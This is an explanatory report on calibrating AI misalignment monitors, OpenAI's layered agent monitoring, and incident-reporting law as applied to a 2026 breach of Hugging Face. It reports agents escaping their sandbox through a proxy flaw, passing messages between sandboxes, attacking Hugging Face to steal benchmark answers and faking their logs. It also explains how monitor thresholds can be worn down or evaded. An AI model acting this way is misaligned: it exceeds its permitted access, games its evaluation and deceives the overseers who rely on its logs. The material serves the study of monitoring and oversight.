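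For example, a service might have 1,000 benign calibration sessions, 900 in English and 100 in Spanish, when half its traffic is now Spanish. Each English session gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56 and each Spanish one a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. Suppose five English and ten Spanish calibration sessions score at least as high as a new Spanish session. The ordinary p-value is 16/1,001 = 0.016. The weighted one is (2.8 + 50 + 5)/1,005 = 0.057, so a monitor with α = 0.05 would no longer raise an alarm.

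Weighting restores the false-alarm guarantee if the weights are correct and benign sessions of a given kind still score as they did before. Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of inputs changes but the behaviour for a given input does not. Weighting cannot correct for a language that is missing from the calibration set.

Unequal weights also make the set less informative. Its effective sample size is the square of the weights' sum divided by the sum of their squares. Here that is about 360, so the 1,000 sessions provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones.

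### WATCH

*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines weighting with betting. It adjusts the weights for mild shifts and raises an alarm only for shifts that weighting cannot correct for. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from hospital records. An influx of young adults is harmless if the training data include plenty of them. But the model may predict badly for patients much older than any in the training data, or for children if a new microbe makes them especially ill.

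WATCH runs two martingales. The main one uses p-values computed from the model's errors, and the secondary one uses only the inputs. All weights start equal. When the secondary martingale crosses its threshold, the system starts training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and converts the classifier's probabilities into density ratios. From then on, the main martingale uses p-values weighted by these ratios. If it still reaches the alarm threshold, the weighting has failed. An alarm from the main martingale alone suggests that the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, as with the new microbe. If both martingales have crossed their thresholds, the inputs have probably moved too far from the old data, as with the much older patients.

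Prinster and colleagues first tested harmless shifts on three tabular datasets on medical spending, superconductors and bicycle rentals. The inputs changed after 500 test points, but the model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least 90% of the time, as intended. In results averaged over 200 runs, the standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm on all three datasets, while WATCH raised no alarms.

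In tests on mildly corrupted images, WATCH raised fewer unnecessary alarms than the standard martingale (7.3 against 25.4 on handwritten digits, and 12.2 against 34.3 on small photographs) but missed slightly more shifts (2.9 against 2.4, and 6.6 against 5.9). On the most heavily corrupted photographs, WATCH missed fewer shifts and raised its alarms sooner, after an average of 130 steps instead of 170.

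When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, WATCH took 121 to 183 steps to detect the change on the three tables, while Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, which tracks the model's error rate directly, took 514 to 985. The standard martingale was as fast as WATCH, so in this test the speed came from betting on conformal p-values rather than from the weights.

These experiments used the true outcome after every prediction, but a safety monitor does not receive true outcomes. An operator could base the main martingale's bets on the monitor's scores instead of its errors. The martingale would then test whether sessions of a given kind still get the same scores, so either an increase in misbehaviour or a harmless change in benign scores could trigger an alarm.

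### When the weights collapse

Estimating the density ratio was the weak point in Leong's experiments. After a drift alarm, Leong's system trains a logistic regression to separate the embeddings of old prompts from those of new ones, and turns its odds into weights between 0.1 and 10. For three of the four classifiers, all except DeBERTa, the regression separated the two groups perfectly. It gave every calibration prompt almost no chance of being new, so every weight fell to the minimum of 0.1. Because the weights were all equal, they left the calibration set practically unchanged.

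An operator could easily overlook this because the effective sample size looks excellent. It was about 300 for the 300 calibration prompts, since equal weights always give the maximum. The collapse happened partly because the embeddings have 768 to 4,096 dimensions, and with so few prompts a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups. Leong confirmed this for Text-Moderation by splitting unshifted prompts into two groups at random. The regression was right on 94% of the prompts it had trained on, but its AUROC on held-out prompts was 0.53, close to chance.

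Leong partly repaired the collapse with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the embeddings vary most. For each prompt, the system outputs a set of possible labels ("harmful", "harmless" or both), and coverage is the share of prompts whose true label is in the set. The target was 90%. With 32 dimensions, coverage on the public jailbreaks rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Llama Guard's effective sample size at 32 dimensions was only about 20, so a small number of prompts determined its threshold.

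The experiment does not establish that weighting restores a false-alarm rate. The calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so coverage was the share of harmful prompts whose prediction sets included "harmful". A looser threshold can raise that share by adding "harmful" to more sets, including those of benign prompts. The system abstains when both labels are in the set, and Leong did not measure how often this happened.

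### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The simplest response to drift is to collect new calibration data. This is easiest after a model update, because the operator knows when it happens and can run previously checked benign prompts through the new version. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* recommends treating a safety classifier as specific to one model version, retraining it at every update, and keeping labelled test sets to catch silent failures.

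When users change, the operator needs recent traffic to recalibrate the threshold, but nobody has checked most of that traffic. Suppose an operator resets the threshold every week so that 1% of the latest 10,000 sessions exceed it. Misbehaviour grows slowly from 0.1% to 4% of sessions, and the monitor scores all of it above benign sessions. Alarms stay at about 1% of traffic by design, but by the end the monitor catches at most a quarter of the misbehaviour. The original threshold would have caught all of it, with alarms rising from 1.1% to about 5% of traffic. This is the contamination problem that Bashari and colleagues study, except that here the contamination grows with each reset.

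Automatic adaptation carries the same risk. Martinez Gil and colleagues learn weights for past scores that make the resulting p-values as uniform as possible, and they assume that the past scores are "ideally" normal. If misbehaviour lasts, the method would learn to make the p-values for misbehaviour uniform too. Weighting a fixed set of checked benign sessions is safer, because new traffic then changes only the weights. But a wave of attacks disguised as security research would give more weight to genuine security questions in the calibration set, which probably score high, so the threshold would rise. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) addresses a harder case, in which the monitored model produces the scores that the test relies on and keeps learning during use.

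Drift detectors can fall into the same trap. A standard conformal martingale adds every new score to its reference set, so after a shift the new scores increasingly resemble the reference and the evidence fades. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026), in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*, call this test-time contamination. They keep the reference set fixed instead. The p-values then depend on one another, as they do whenever tests share a calibration set, and a gambler could get rich from a peculiarity of the set alone. To prevent this, they subtract |η|ε from each betting factor, where

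ε = √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)).

This is the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz bound from Bates and colleagues' setting. With n = 1,000 and δ = 0.1 it is again 0.039, so the capital grows systematically only if the average p-value is more than 0.039 away from 0.5. With n = 100 the margin is 0.12, which is too wide to detect many real shifts. In tests on corrupted images, the fixed reference outperformed the growing one once it had about 500 items, and in simulations it also detected gradual drift faster. The stated false-alarm rate α holds for all but a fraction δ of reference sets. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) bounds the overall rate by α + δ, by assuming that the remaining sets always produce a false alarm.

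*Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) avoids the deduction by using the exact form of the dependence. The n reference scores leave n + 1 gaps for new scores to fall into. If t new scores have arrived and k of them fell into a particular gap, the next one falls there with probability (k + 1)/(n + 1 + t). Bets at these odds are fair without any margin for error.

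Comparing traffic against a fixed reference preserves the evidence of slow change, but harmless changes also keep counting as evidence. The operator eventually has to decide whether the new traffic is acceptable, and cannot do so from the scores alone.

In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) train probes on a safety classifier's hidden states to estimate how likely each verdict is to violate the operator's written policy. A sustained rise in likely errors sets off a drift alarm and an audit of labelled examples from current traffic. The system retrains the probes on some of these examples and tests them on others. It accepts the update only if the share of harmful items caught, and the share of harmless items blocked, are about as good as before the drift. If no update passes, the audit grows until the label budget runs out, and then the operator has to fine-tune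 the classifier itself.

Sandoval and Topcu tested this on Llama Guard 3 with ten categories of harm absent from the probes' training data, running ten episodes for each. The repair met the old standard within the label budget in 79 of the 100 episodes, and in 87 when only the amount of available data limited the audit. The labels came from another language model, GPT-5-Nano, and agreed well but not perfectly with human labels.

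Detection was less impressive. In a separate test, the share of injected items rose steadily from 0 to 30% over 19,000 items, and all 100 runs raised an alarm, at a median share of 11.5%. By then, about 7,300 items had passed since the rise began, roughly 420 of them injected. Slower growth would give an attacker more time. After a successful repair, the system adds the new category to its reference traffic at its share at the time of the alarm. The drift detector then treats that level of attack as normal, so the operator depends on the repaired classifier to catch individual attacks.

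## OpenAI's layered monitoring of its own agents

OpenAI monitors its own AI agents with a cascade, a chain of detectors in which those needing little computation screen most of the traffic and those needing more examine what remains. The company described the system on 29 October 2026 in *How we detect frontier model misalignment*. It uses "misalignment" for model behaviour that departs from what it expects, such as deceiving people, acting without authorisation or manipulating a test. Even with the cascade, monitoring adds about 20% to the computation the monitored model itself uses, according to Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación*.

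### The four layers

NDTV Profit and the Spanish-language news site Diario TI (2026) describe the stages:

- **Layer 0** consists of activation probes. OpenAI tunes them to miss as little as possible, at the price of more false alarms.
- **Layer 1** is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, its written reasoning and its use of tools.
- **Layer 2** is an investigating agent that reconstructs what happened. It can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents that need a response, and another looks for behaviour worth studying.
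- **Layer 3** covers sensitive workloads. It compares the transcript with network logs and other records from outside the conversation before the system calls a person. For other workloads, the Layer 2 security investigator can call a person directly.

The system also sends Layer 1 a random 5% of the traffic that the probes do not flag, because OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

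OpenAI skips the probes and sends traffic straight to Layer 1 when it trains its most capable models with reinforcement learning (training by reward) and when employees use Codex, its coding agent. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity, presumably because a filter that flags most of its input saves little work. Layer 1 checks this traffic at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. OpenAI is moving towards checks at most 30 minutes apart.

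According to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*, the monitoring system covers every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that it covered most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments that use tools.

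OpenAI does not change the model's reward when the monitors flag a training sample. If flagged samples received lower rewards, the model could learn to hide its misconduct instead of stopping it. A calibrated threshold would not reveal the hidden misconduct, because it controls false alarms but not misses.

### Two detections and a dismissed warning

OpenAI tested the expanded system on the recorded behaviour of the agents that breached the AI platform Hugging Face in July. In this test, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain them, and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on the agents' evaluations when the incident happened.

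The other result comes from a live training run in September, when a model reached the internet from an environment that should have had no connection. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then paused its frontier reinforcement learning to strengthen containment. The Tribune reports that training resumed 11 days later, on 1 October.

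Two detections are weak evidence of the monitors' power. If the two incidents were a random sample, a system that catches only 22% of incidents would still catch both about 5% of the time (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The sample also isn't random. OpenAI expanded the system in response to the July incident, so the replay tests it on a case its designers already knew. The September case is public because the monitors caught it, and a similar case that they missed might never have become public.

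The replay also does not test whether a person would act on the alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a cybersecurity tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June to suspicious activity by the agents. On-call staff decided that the evaluation did not need to stop. OpenAI believes the alert in the replay would have given responders time to interrupt the agents, but this assumes they would have judged it correctly.

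Diario TI reports that false alarms prevent OpenAI from paging staff around the clock for every workload. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at any hour. Other traffic triggers pages only during working hours, and paging is off for internal Codex traffic. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause an agent's work if nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. A false alarm at night would then halt legitimate work instead of waiting until morning.

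When the system or a person decides to stop a research job, OpenAI's Control Room service cuts off the job's model output within 35 seconds of the instruction (Raj, 2026, *Stopped in 35 secs*). OpenAI announced the service in November.

### The false-alarm rate of a cascade

Leaving aside the random 5%, a benign session reaches a person only if every layer flags it. For a cascade of probes, reviewer and investigator, the false-alarm rate is

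P(probes flag) × P(reviewer flags | probes flagged) × P(investigator flags | both flagged),

where all three probabilities are for benign sessions. It is tempting to measure each layer on ordinary benign traffic and multiply the results. That is correct only if the layers make their errors independently. The table gives invented rates for a case where they don't.

| Layer | Flags on ordinary benign sessions | Flags on benign sessions that reach it |
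|---|---|---|
| Probes | 10% | 10% |
| Reviewer | 2% | 10% |
| Investigator | 1% | 20% |
| Product | 0.002% | 0.2% |

An operator who multiplied the ordinary rates would expect 20 false alarms in a million benign sessions but get 2,000. The benign sessions that reach the investigator are unusual. An authorised security test, for example, involves passwords and network scans, so all three layers may flag it as an attack.

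A cascade raises an alarm only when every layer flags the same case, so its false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic cannot exceed that of its strictest layer, which is 1% here. Later layers remove the most false alarms when they use information that earlier layers lacked. For example, a network log can show that an agent never made a connection, even if its transcript looks suspicious.

Sending a random 5% of passed sessions to the reviewer can also cause false alarms, but it adds few. In the example, the probes pass 90% of benign sessions, so the reviewer receives an extra 4.5% of all benign sessions. It flags about 1.1% of these, the rate on passed sessions needed for its overall rate to be 2%. If the investigator confirms a tenth of those flags, the total false-alarm rate rises from 0.2% to 0.205%. The reviewer's workload grows much more, from 10% to 14.5% of benign sessions.

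The cascade's power is also a product of conditional rates. If each of the three layers catches 90% of the bad sessions that reach it, the cascade catches only 73%. This explains why OpenAI tunes the probes to miss few bad sessions. Later layers can discard a false alarm from the probes using some extra computing time, but a bad session that the probes don't flag reaches those layers only if it falls into the random 5%.

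### Calibrating the whole cascade

An operator can avoid estimating the conditional rates by treating the cascade as one detector, as with the calibrated combined score for pooled monitors. The operator fixes the settings of every layer, then runs n benign sessions through the entire system, including the random draw. Each session's final score is the last layer's suspicion score, or 0 if an earlier layer dropped the session. A new session goes through the same steps, so its conformal p-value is valid no matter how the layers' errors depend on one another.

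Suppose n = 99,999 and the layers behave as in the example. The probes send about 1,000 of the calibration sessions to the investigator, and the random draw sends another 50. The rest score 0. For a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, the threshold is the tenth-highest score, and a million benign sessions produce at most 100 false alarms on average. Calibration takes modest compute because only about 1,050 sessions need the compute-intensive investigator.

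Checking that all 99,999 sessions are benign would be much harder. A person using Bashari and colleagues' method could examine only the highest-scoring sessions and remove confirmed misbehaviour. Their condition on the number of labelled sessions allows ten here.

If the last layer outputs only "alert" or "no alert", the operator has no threshold to adjust but can still measure the false-alarm rate. If 2,995 independent benign sessions produced no alerts, the operator could conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1%.

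The system examines long tasks repeatedly, so alarms should be counted per complete task, and each task's calibration score should be the highest final score it receives. Traffic that skips the probes goes through a different cascade and needs its own calibration set.

Frontier training is the hardest case because the model changes at every training step, so last week's sessions came from a different model. A developer could rerun the same tasks on the latest version, but someone would still have to check that the new sessions were benign, and the model would keep changing afterwards.

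The operator can derive α from the number of false alarms staff will tolerate. If a system handles a million benign tasks a week and staff will accept one false page a week, α is one in a million. A conformal threshold at that level needs at least 999,999 benign tasks for calibration. A team without that much data has to accept more false pages or limit who gets paged and when.

### Estimating misses from the random 5%

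Conformal calibration uses only benign sessions, so it cannot show how much misbehaviour the probes miss. The random 5% sample of sessions that the probes passed provides an estimate. If the later layers and a human reviewer confirm two cases of misbehaviour in the sample, the estimate is 2/0.05 = 40 cases among all passed sessions, because each one had a 1 in 20 chance of selection.

The estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 6 to 141 cases. If passed traffic contains N cases, the number in the sample follows a binomial distribution with N trials and probability 0.05. The interval includes every N for which the probability of sampling two or more cases and the probability of sampling two or fewer are both at least 2.5%. Finding no cases would not prove safety either, because 58 missed cases would all stay out of the sample about 5% of the time.

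The estimate of misses can also be used to estimate the probes' power on real misbehaviour. If the later layers confirm 60 cases among the sessions the probes flagged in the same period, the probes caught 60 of about 100, or 60%. The interval for the missed cases gives a power between 30% and 91%.

These numbers include only misbehaviour that the later layers detect, because the sampled sessions go to the Layer 1 reviewer rather than directly to a person. If the later layers detect half of the cases in both flagged and passed traffic, the true totals are 120 and 80, and the power is still 60%. But the reviewer may tend to miss the same cases as the probes. The later layers would then detect a smaller share of the cases in passed traffic than in flagged traffic, and the probes' real power would be below 60%.

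Such an audit is slow when misbehaviour is rare. Suppose 20 sessions in a million involve misbehaviour and the probes miss a tenth of them. That leaves two missed cases per million sessions, and the random 5% sample catches one case per ten million sessions on average. An estimate with a standard error of 20% needs 25 cases, or about 250 million sessions. In a December 2026 post on measuring alignment, OpenAI acknowledged that rare failures may take prolonged observation to detect.

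If most misses lie just below the probes' threshold, an operator can find more of them and make the estimate more precise with the same number of reviews by sampling unevenly. The tenth of passed sessions with the highest probe scores might get a 25% chance of review and the rest a chance of about 2.8%, which again comes to 5% overall. Each confirmed case in the high-scoring group then counts as 4 cases, and each one in the other group counts as about 36. Every passed session must have some chance of review, because otherwise the estimate would leave out misbehaviour in sessions with very low scores.

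The 5% sample provides no information about the workloads that skip the probes. Layer 1 already checks all of that traffic, but what it misses still has to be estimated. Sending a random sample of the sessions it clears to the investigator or to a person would provide that estimate in the same way. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among its methods for evaluating the system, and these could serve this purpose.

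### Published figures

Diario TI notes that OpenAI's description contains no detection rates. The accounts in Diario TI, NDTV Profit and The Tribune also give no false-alarm rate for any layer or for the whole cascade, and no calibration method or number of calibration sessions. OpenAI reported that monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two sibling models, Terra and Luna, but acknowledged that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Without false-alarm rates, it is also unclear how much of the difference came from the Sol monitors flagging more sessions.

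Alert counts can partly fill this gap because they limit how high the false-alarm rate can be, although they don't measure misses. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents revealing misalignment risks* describes an earlier version of the monitoring, which had reviewed tens of millions of agent sessions by March 2026. If a monitor reviews 20 million sessions, nearly all benign, and raises 1,000 alerts, its observed false-alarm rate is at most about 0.005%, even if every alert was false. If 600 of those alerts came from employees deliberately testing the monitor, at most 400 were false, and the limit falls to about 0.002%.

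Counts are also difficult to compare over time. OpenAI warns in its December post that changes in users, tasks and settings complicate comparisons between models. A rise in alerts after October could reflect wider coverage, more sensitive monitors or worse behaviour.

OpenAI offers customers a version of the monitoring that does not routinely pass cases to OpenAI staff. This version can stop a conversation automatically. OpenAI's documentation, *Misalignment monitoring*, says that a flag does not establish that the agent disobeyed instructions. It also warns that the system can miss problems and flag legitimate activity, but gives no rates for either. Customers have no general way to resume a stopped conversation, so a false alarm can leave their task unfinished. The monitor runs in parallel with the agent, so even a correct flag may appear after the action is complete.

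Outside evaluators may supply some of the missing numbers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, an independent evaluation group, will assess monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviews transcripts of internal use after the fact, with monitors that are weaker models than the ones they watch. Anthropic says that most high-risk internal use takes place where monitors operate, but does not publish the percentage. The one figure it has published that allows a comparison with OpenAI is a 0.2% sampling rate for part of its traffic, which included incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations. At this rate, about 350 incidents would have to occur before the sample had an even chance of including one, compared with 14 at OpenAI's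 5%. However, OpenAI samples traffic that the probes have already screened, whereas Anthropic's sample is the only review that this part of its traffic gets.

Google DeepMind's closest figures come from its cascade of probes and a language model for Gemini, which targets misuse by customers rather than the conduct of internal agents. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* reports that in Google DeepMind's tests on requests for help with cyberattacks, existing jailbreaks still succeeded against every method more than 1% of the time.

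## The Hugging Face breach under the reporting laws

An alarm from a monitor goes to the developer's own staff. Whether the developer must then tell a public authority depends on the reporting trigger, which is the event or finding that creates a legal duty to notify. Some triggers require harm, while others depend on what the model did or what the developer has learned about it. The difference matters because monitors detect a model's conduct but rarely its consequences.

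The July 2026 breach of Hugging Face is a hard case for these rules because OpenAI's agents escaped control and attacked the company, but nobody has reported any injuries and the known damage was limited. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but California officials said the breach did not meet the state's reporting threshold.

### The breach and how it became known

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws. John Lindsay of OpenAI told California legislators on 10 August that agents in separate sandboxes had improvised a way to pass information to one another through shared software (CalMatters, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He said that one of the models was a highly persistent internal prototype and that the tests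 ran with reduced safeguards.

The California State Assembly's background paper for the hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), describes how the agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw they found in the proxy server between the test environment and the internet. Once outside, they inferred that Hugging Face might store the benchmark's answers and broke into its systems to get them.

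Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The AI agents were active inside the company's systems for about two and a half days. They accessed no customer content except five datasets that seemed to relate to ExploitGym or a similar benchmark. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack. Agents also faked parts of their activity logs.

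Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible. Three cases in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems became known only because Anthropic then searched about 141,000 logs of its own tests.

### The EU's definition and the rule for high-risk systems

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Under Article 3(49), which DLA Piper (2025) quotes, a serious incident is a malfunction or other incident involving an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of four kinds of harm:

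- a death or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition therefore requires harm, so an agent that escapes its sandbox but harms nobody has not caused a serious incident.

Article 73 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to report serious incidents to national authorities. The Polish newspaper Gazeta Prawna's *Firma wykryła groźny błąd AI. Sam restart systemu nie wystarczy* gives the deadlines. A provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident, or ten days if someone has died. The limit is two days for a widespread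 infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A provider that is still investigating can file an incomplete report and add to it later.

The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) describes the starting point for reporting as awareness of a potentially serious incident, together with at least a reasonable likelihood that the AI system caused it. On this reading, a provider cannot wait for certainty, but an unconfirmed alarm would rarely be enough by itself. For example, a provider whose monitor flags odd scores from a hiring system has nothing to report if nobody has suffered any of the listed harms. But if rejected applicants have already shown that they suffered unlawful discrimination, the same alarm could make it reasonably likely that the system caused it.

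The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) lists an early warning system as one aim of the reporting duty. Because harm triggers the duty, the warning mainly helps protect later victims. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, also criticise the draft for assuming that one system causes each incident in a single occurrence. An attack by 700 agents that exchange messages doesn't fit that assumption well.

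Article 73 did not cover the July breach. The agents were part of an internal test, not a high-risk system on the EU market, and the European Commission had planned for the article to apply only from August 2026.

### The EU's rule for the most capable models

The Act places a separate duty on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", its category for the most capable models. They must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents, under Article 55(1)(c) as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. They report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

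This duty took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office could enforce it from August 2026 (Christoph, *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, 2026). OpenAI was therefore subject to it in July, shortly before enforcement began. Fines can now reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). The AI Office also runs an anonymous channel for insiders, so it does not have to rely entirely on developers to report themselves.

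The Act does not say how many days "without undue delay" allows. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, gives limits for different kinds of incident:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach;
- ten days for a death;
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

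The reporting period starts when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough. An alarm showing an agent inside another company's network could therefore start the five-day period even if the investigation is incomplete. An alarm showing only that an agent is behaving oddly could not start it, because odd behavior alone doesn't indicate a breach.

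Commentators disagree about whether OpenAI had to notify the AI Office. In *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, Hennis (2026) doubts that the Act required it. In the Lawfare article *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

Under the Act's wording, a similar incident could escape the rule in at least two ways. First, it might not meet the harm requirement. It is already debatable whether reading five datasets of test material amounts to serious harm to property. If OpenAI had stopped the agents after they left the sandbox but before they reached Hugging Face, the same failure of control would have had no victim.

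The other is the Act's scope. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before its provider places it on the market. The July breach involved both GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released, and the internal prototype. If it had involved only the prototype, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the Act did not apply. This gap is large because developers test their most capable models before release, often with fewer safeguards.

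### California's SB 53

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
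- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury";
- a model that "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring".

The last kind counts only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to causing over $1 billion in damage.

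The first three kinds of incident require harm, while the fourth requires certain conduct and a finding about risk, so a developer may have to report it even if nobody was harmed. The developer must report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident". If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

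At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of Cal OES said that the OpenAI hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. This makes sense for the three kinds of incident based on harm, because nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage anywhere near $1 billion. The agents' conduct was of the right type, since the definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control.

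The fourth kind of incident is harder to dismiss, because agents that leave secret messages and fake their logs may be using deception to subvert monitoring. SB 53 excepts only evaluations designed to elicit this kind of deception, and ExploitGym tests the ability to exploit software flaws. Mission Local describes the exception more broadly, saying the law covers incidents outside an evaluation. The agents' behaviour must also have demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the law gives no method for measuring that. Snow's comments came about two weeks before METR published its findings on the agents' messages and logs.

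An unconfirmed alarm would probably not start the 15-day reporting period. The law refers to discovering an incident, not suspecting one, although it does not define discovery. Deception flagged by an alarm could become reportable once staff had confirmed it and judged that it increased catastrophic risk. The developer would make that judgement, at least at first.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their systems, normally every three months. They can submit both these summaries and incident reports through the portal described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A quarterly summary could mention a pattern of alarms that never became an incident, but it would arrive too late to help stop an attack in progress.

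### New York's RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not apply to the breach. In the bill that the legislature passed in June 2025, safety incidents included a model acting autonomously and a critical failure of controls, as well as harm, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The Hugging Face breach would have been more likely to qualify under that wording than under California's three kinds of incident based on harm.

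The bill gave developers 72 hours to report an incident, starting when they learned of it or had enough facts to reasonably believe one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, with amendments agreed, her office described the limit as 72 hours from determining that an incident had occurred. A developer may reasonably believe that an incident occurred well before it determines that one did. An alarm alone would not start the 72 hours under either wording, but an alarm supported by a quick look at the logs might do so under the earlier one.

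Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, see the Act as an important step but argue that it gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They also point out that reports will be unreliable until someone develops standards for AI incidents, since none exist. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, the first in the United States to require third-party safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

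### Federal demands and bills

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, but the White House demanded incident reports in October 2026, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. The task force then put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of designing a reporting process.

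The demand covers incidents in general, with no stated threshold of harm. Hoefer's account does not define an incident or specify when suspicion becomes knowledge, so "immediately" could mean after the first alarm, after a person reviews it, or after an investigation.

The day after the task force's first formal meeting, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and two security agencies published voluntary practices for the training and evaluation of advanced agents. Under these practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being told to, does something significant that undermines the limits or safeguards its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The July breach fits this definition well, and so would an escape that went no further than the sandbox boundary.

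The practices also define a near miss, an event that did not become a control incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. They set up channels for sharing both kinds of event with the agencies. The practices are voluntary, so an alarm creates no legal duty under them, and Hoefer mentions no deadline. An alarm about an attempted escape could indicate a near miss only if the alarm is genuine, so someone still has to establish what happened.

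The cause also matters, because the practices exclude cases in which an attacker directs the agent, for example through a prompt injection. Gao's AgentDojo probes were meant to detect such cases, so even their correct alarms would not have identified control incidents. A monitor's score usually does not show whether an agent acted on its own or followed an attacker's hidden instruction.

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, two weeks before the agents' attack on Hugging Face began (PYMNTS, *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*, 2026). His announcement appears in the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The bill would give developers seven days from discovering dangerous activity to report it to the Department of Commerce. The department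 would have to notify congressional leaders of the most serious cases within 48 hours.

Moran's bill would require reports of attempts "to evade human oversight or resist shutdown" and of evidence that a model can speed up the development of more powerful AI, even if no harm occurs. The word "discovering" again suggests that an unconfirmed alarm would not be enough, but an initial report could be incomplete, and the department would set more precise thresholds after consulting developers and outside experts.

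Moran and Representative Ted Lieu responded to the breach in July with another bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the government order the shutdown of dangerous systems and would require incident reports, according to Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026). A June draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte combined incident reporting with a three-year override of state laws on model development, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. None of these proposals has become law.

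### What an early alarm would have changed

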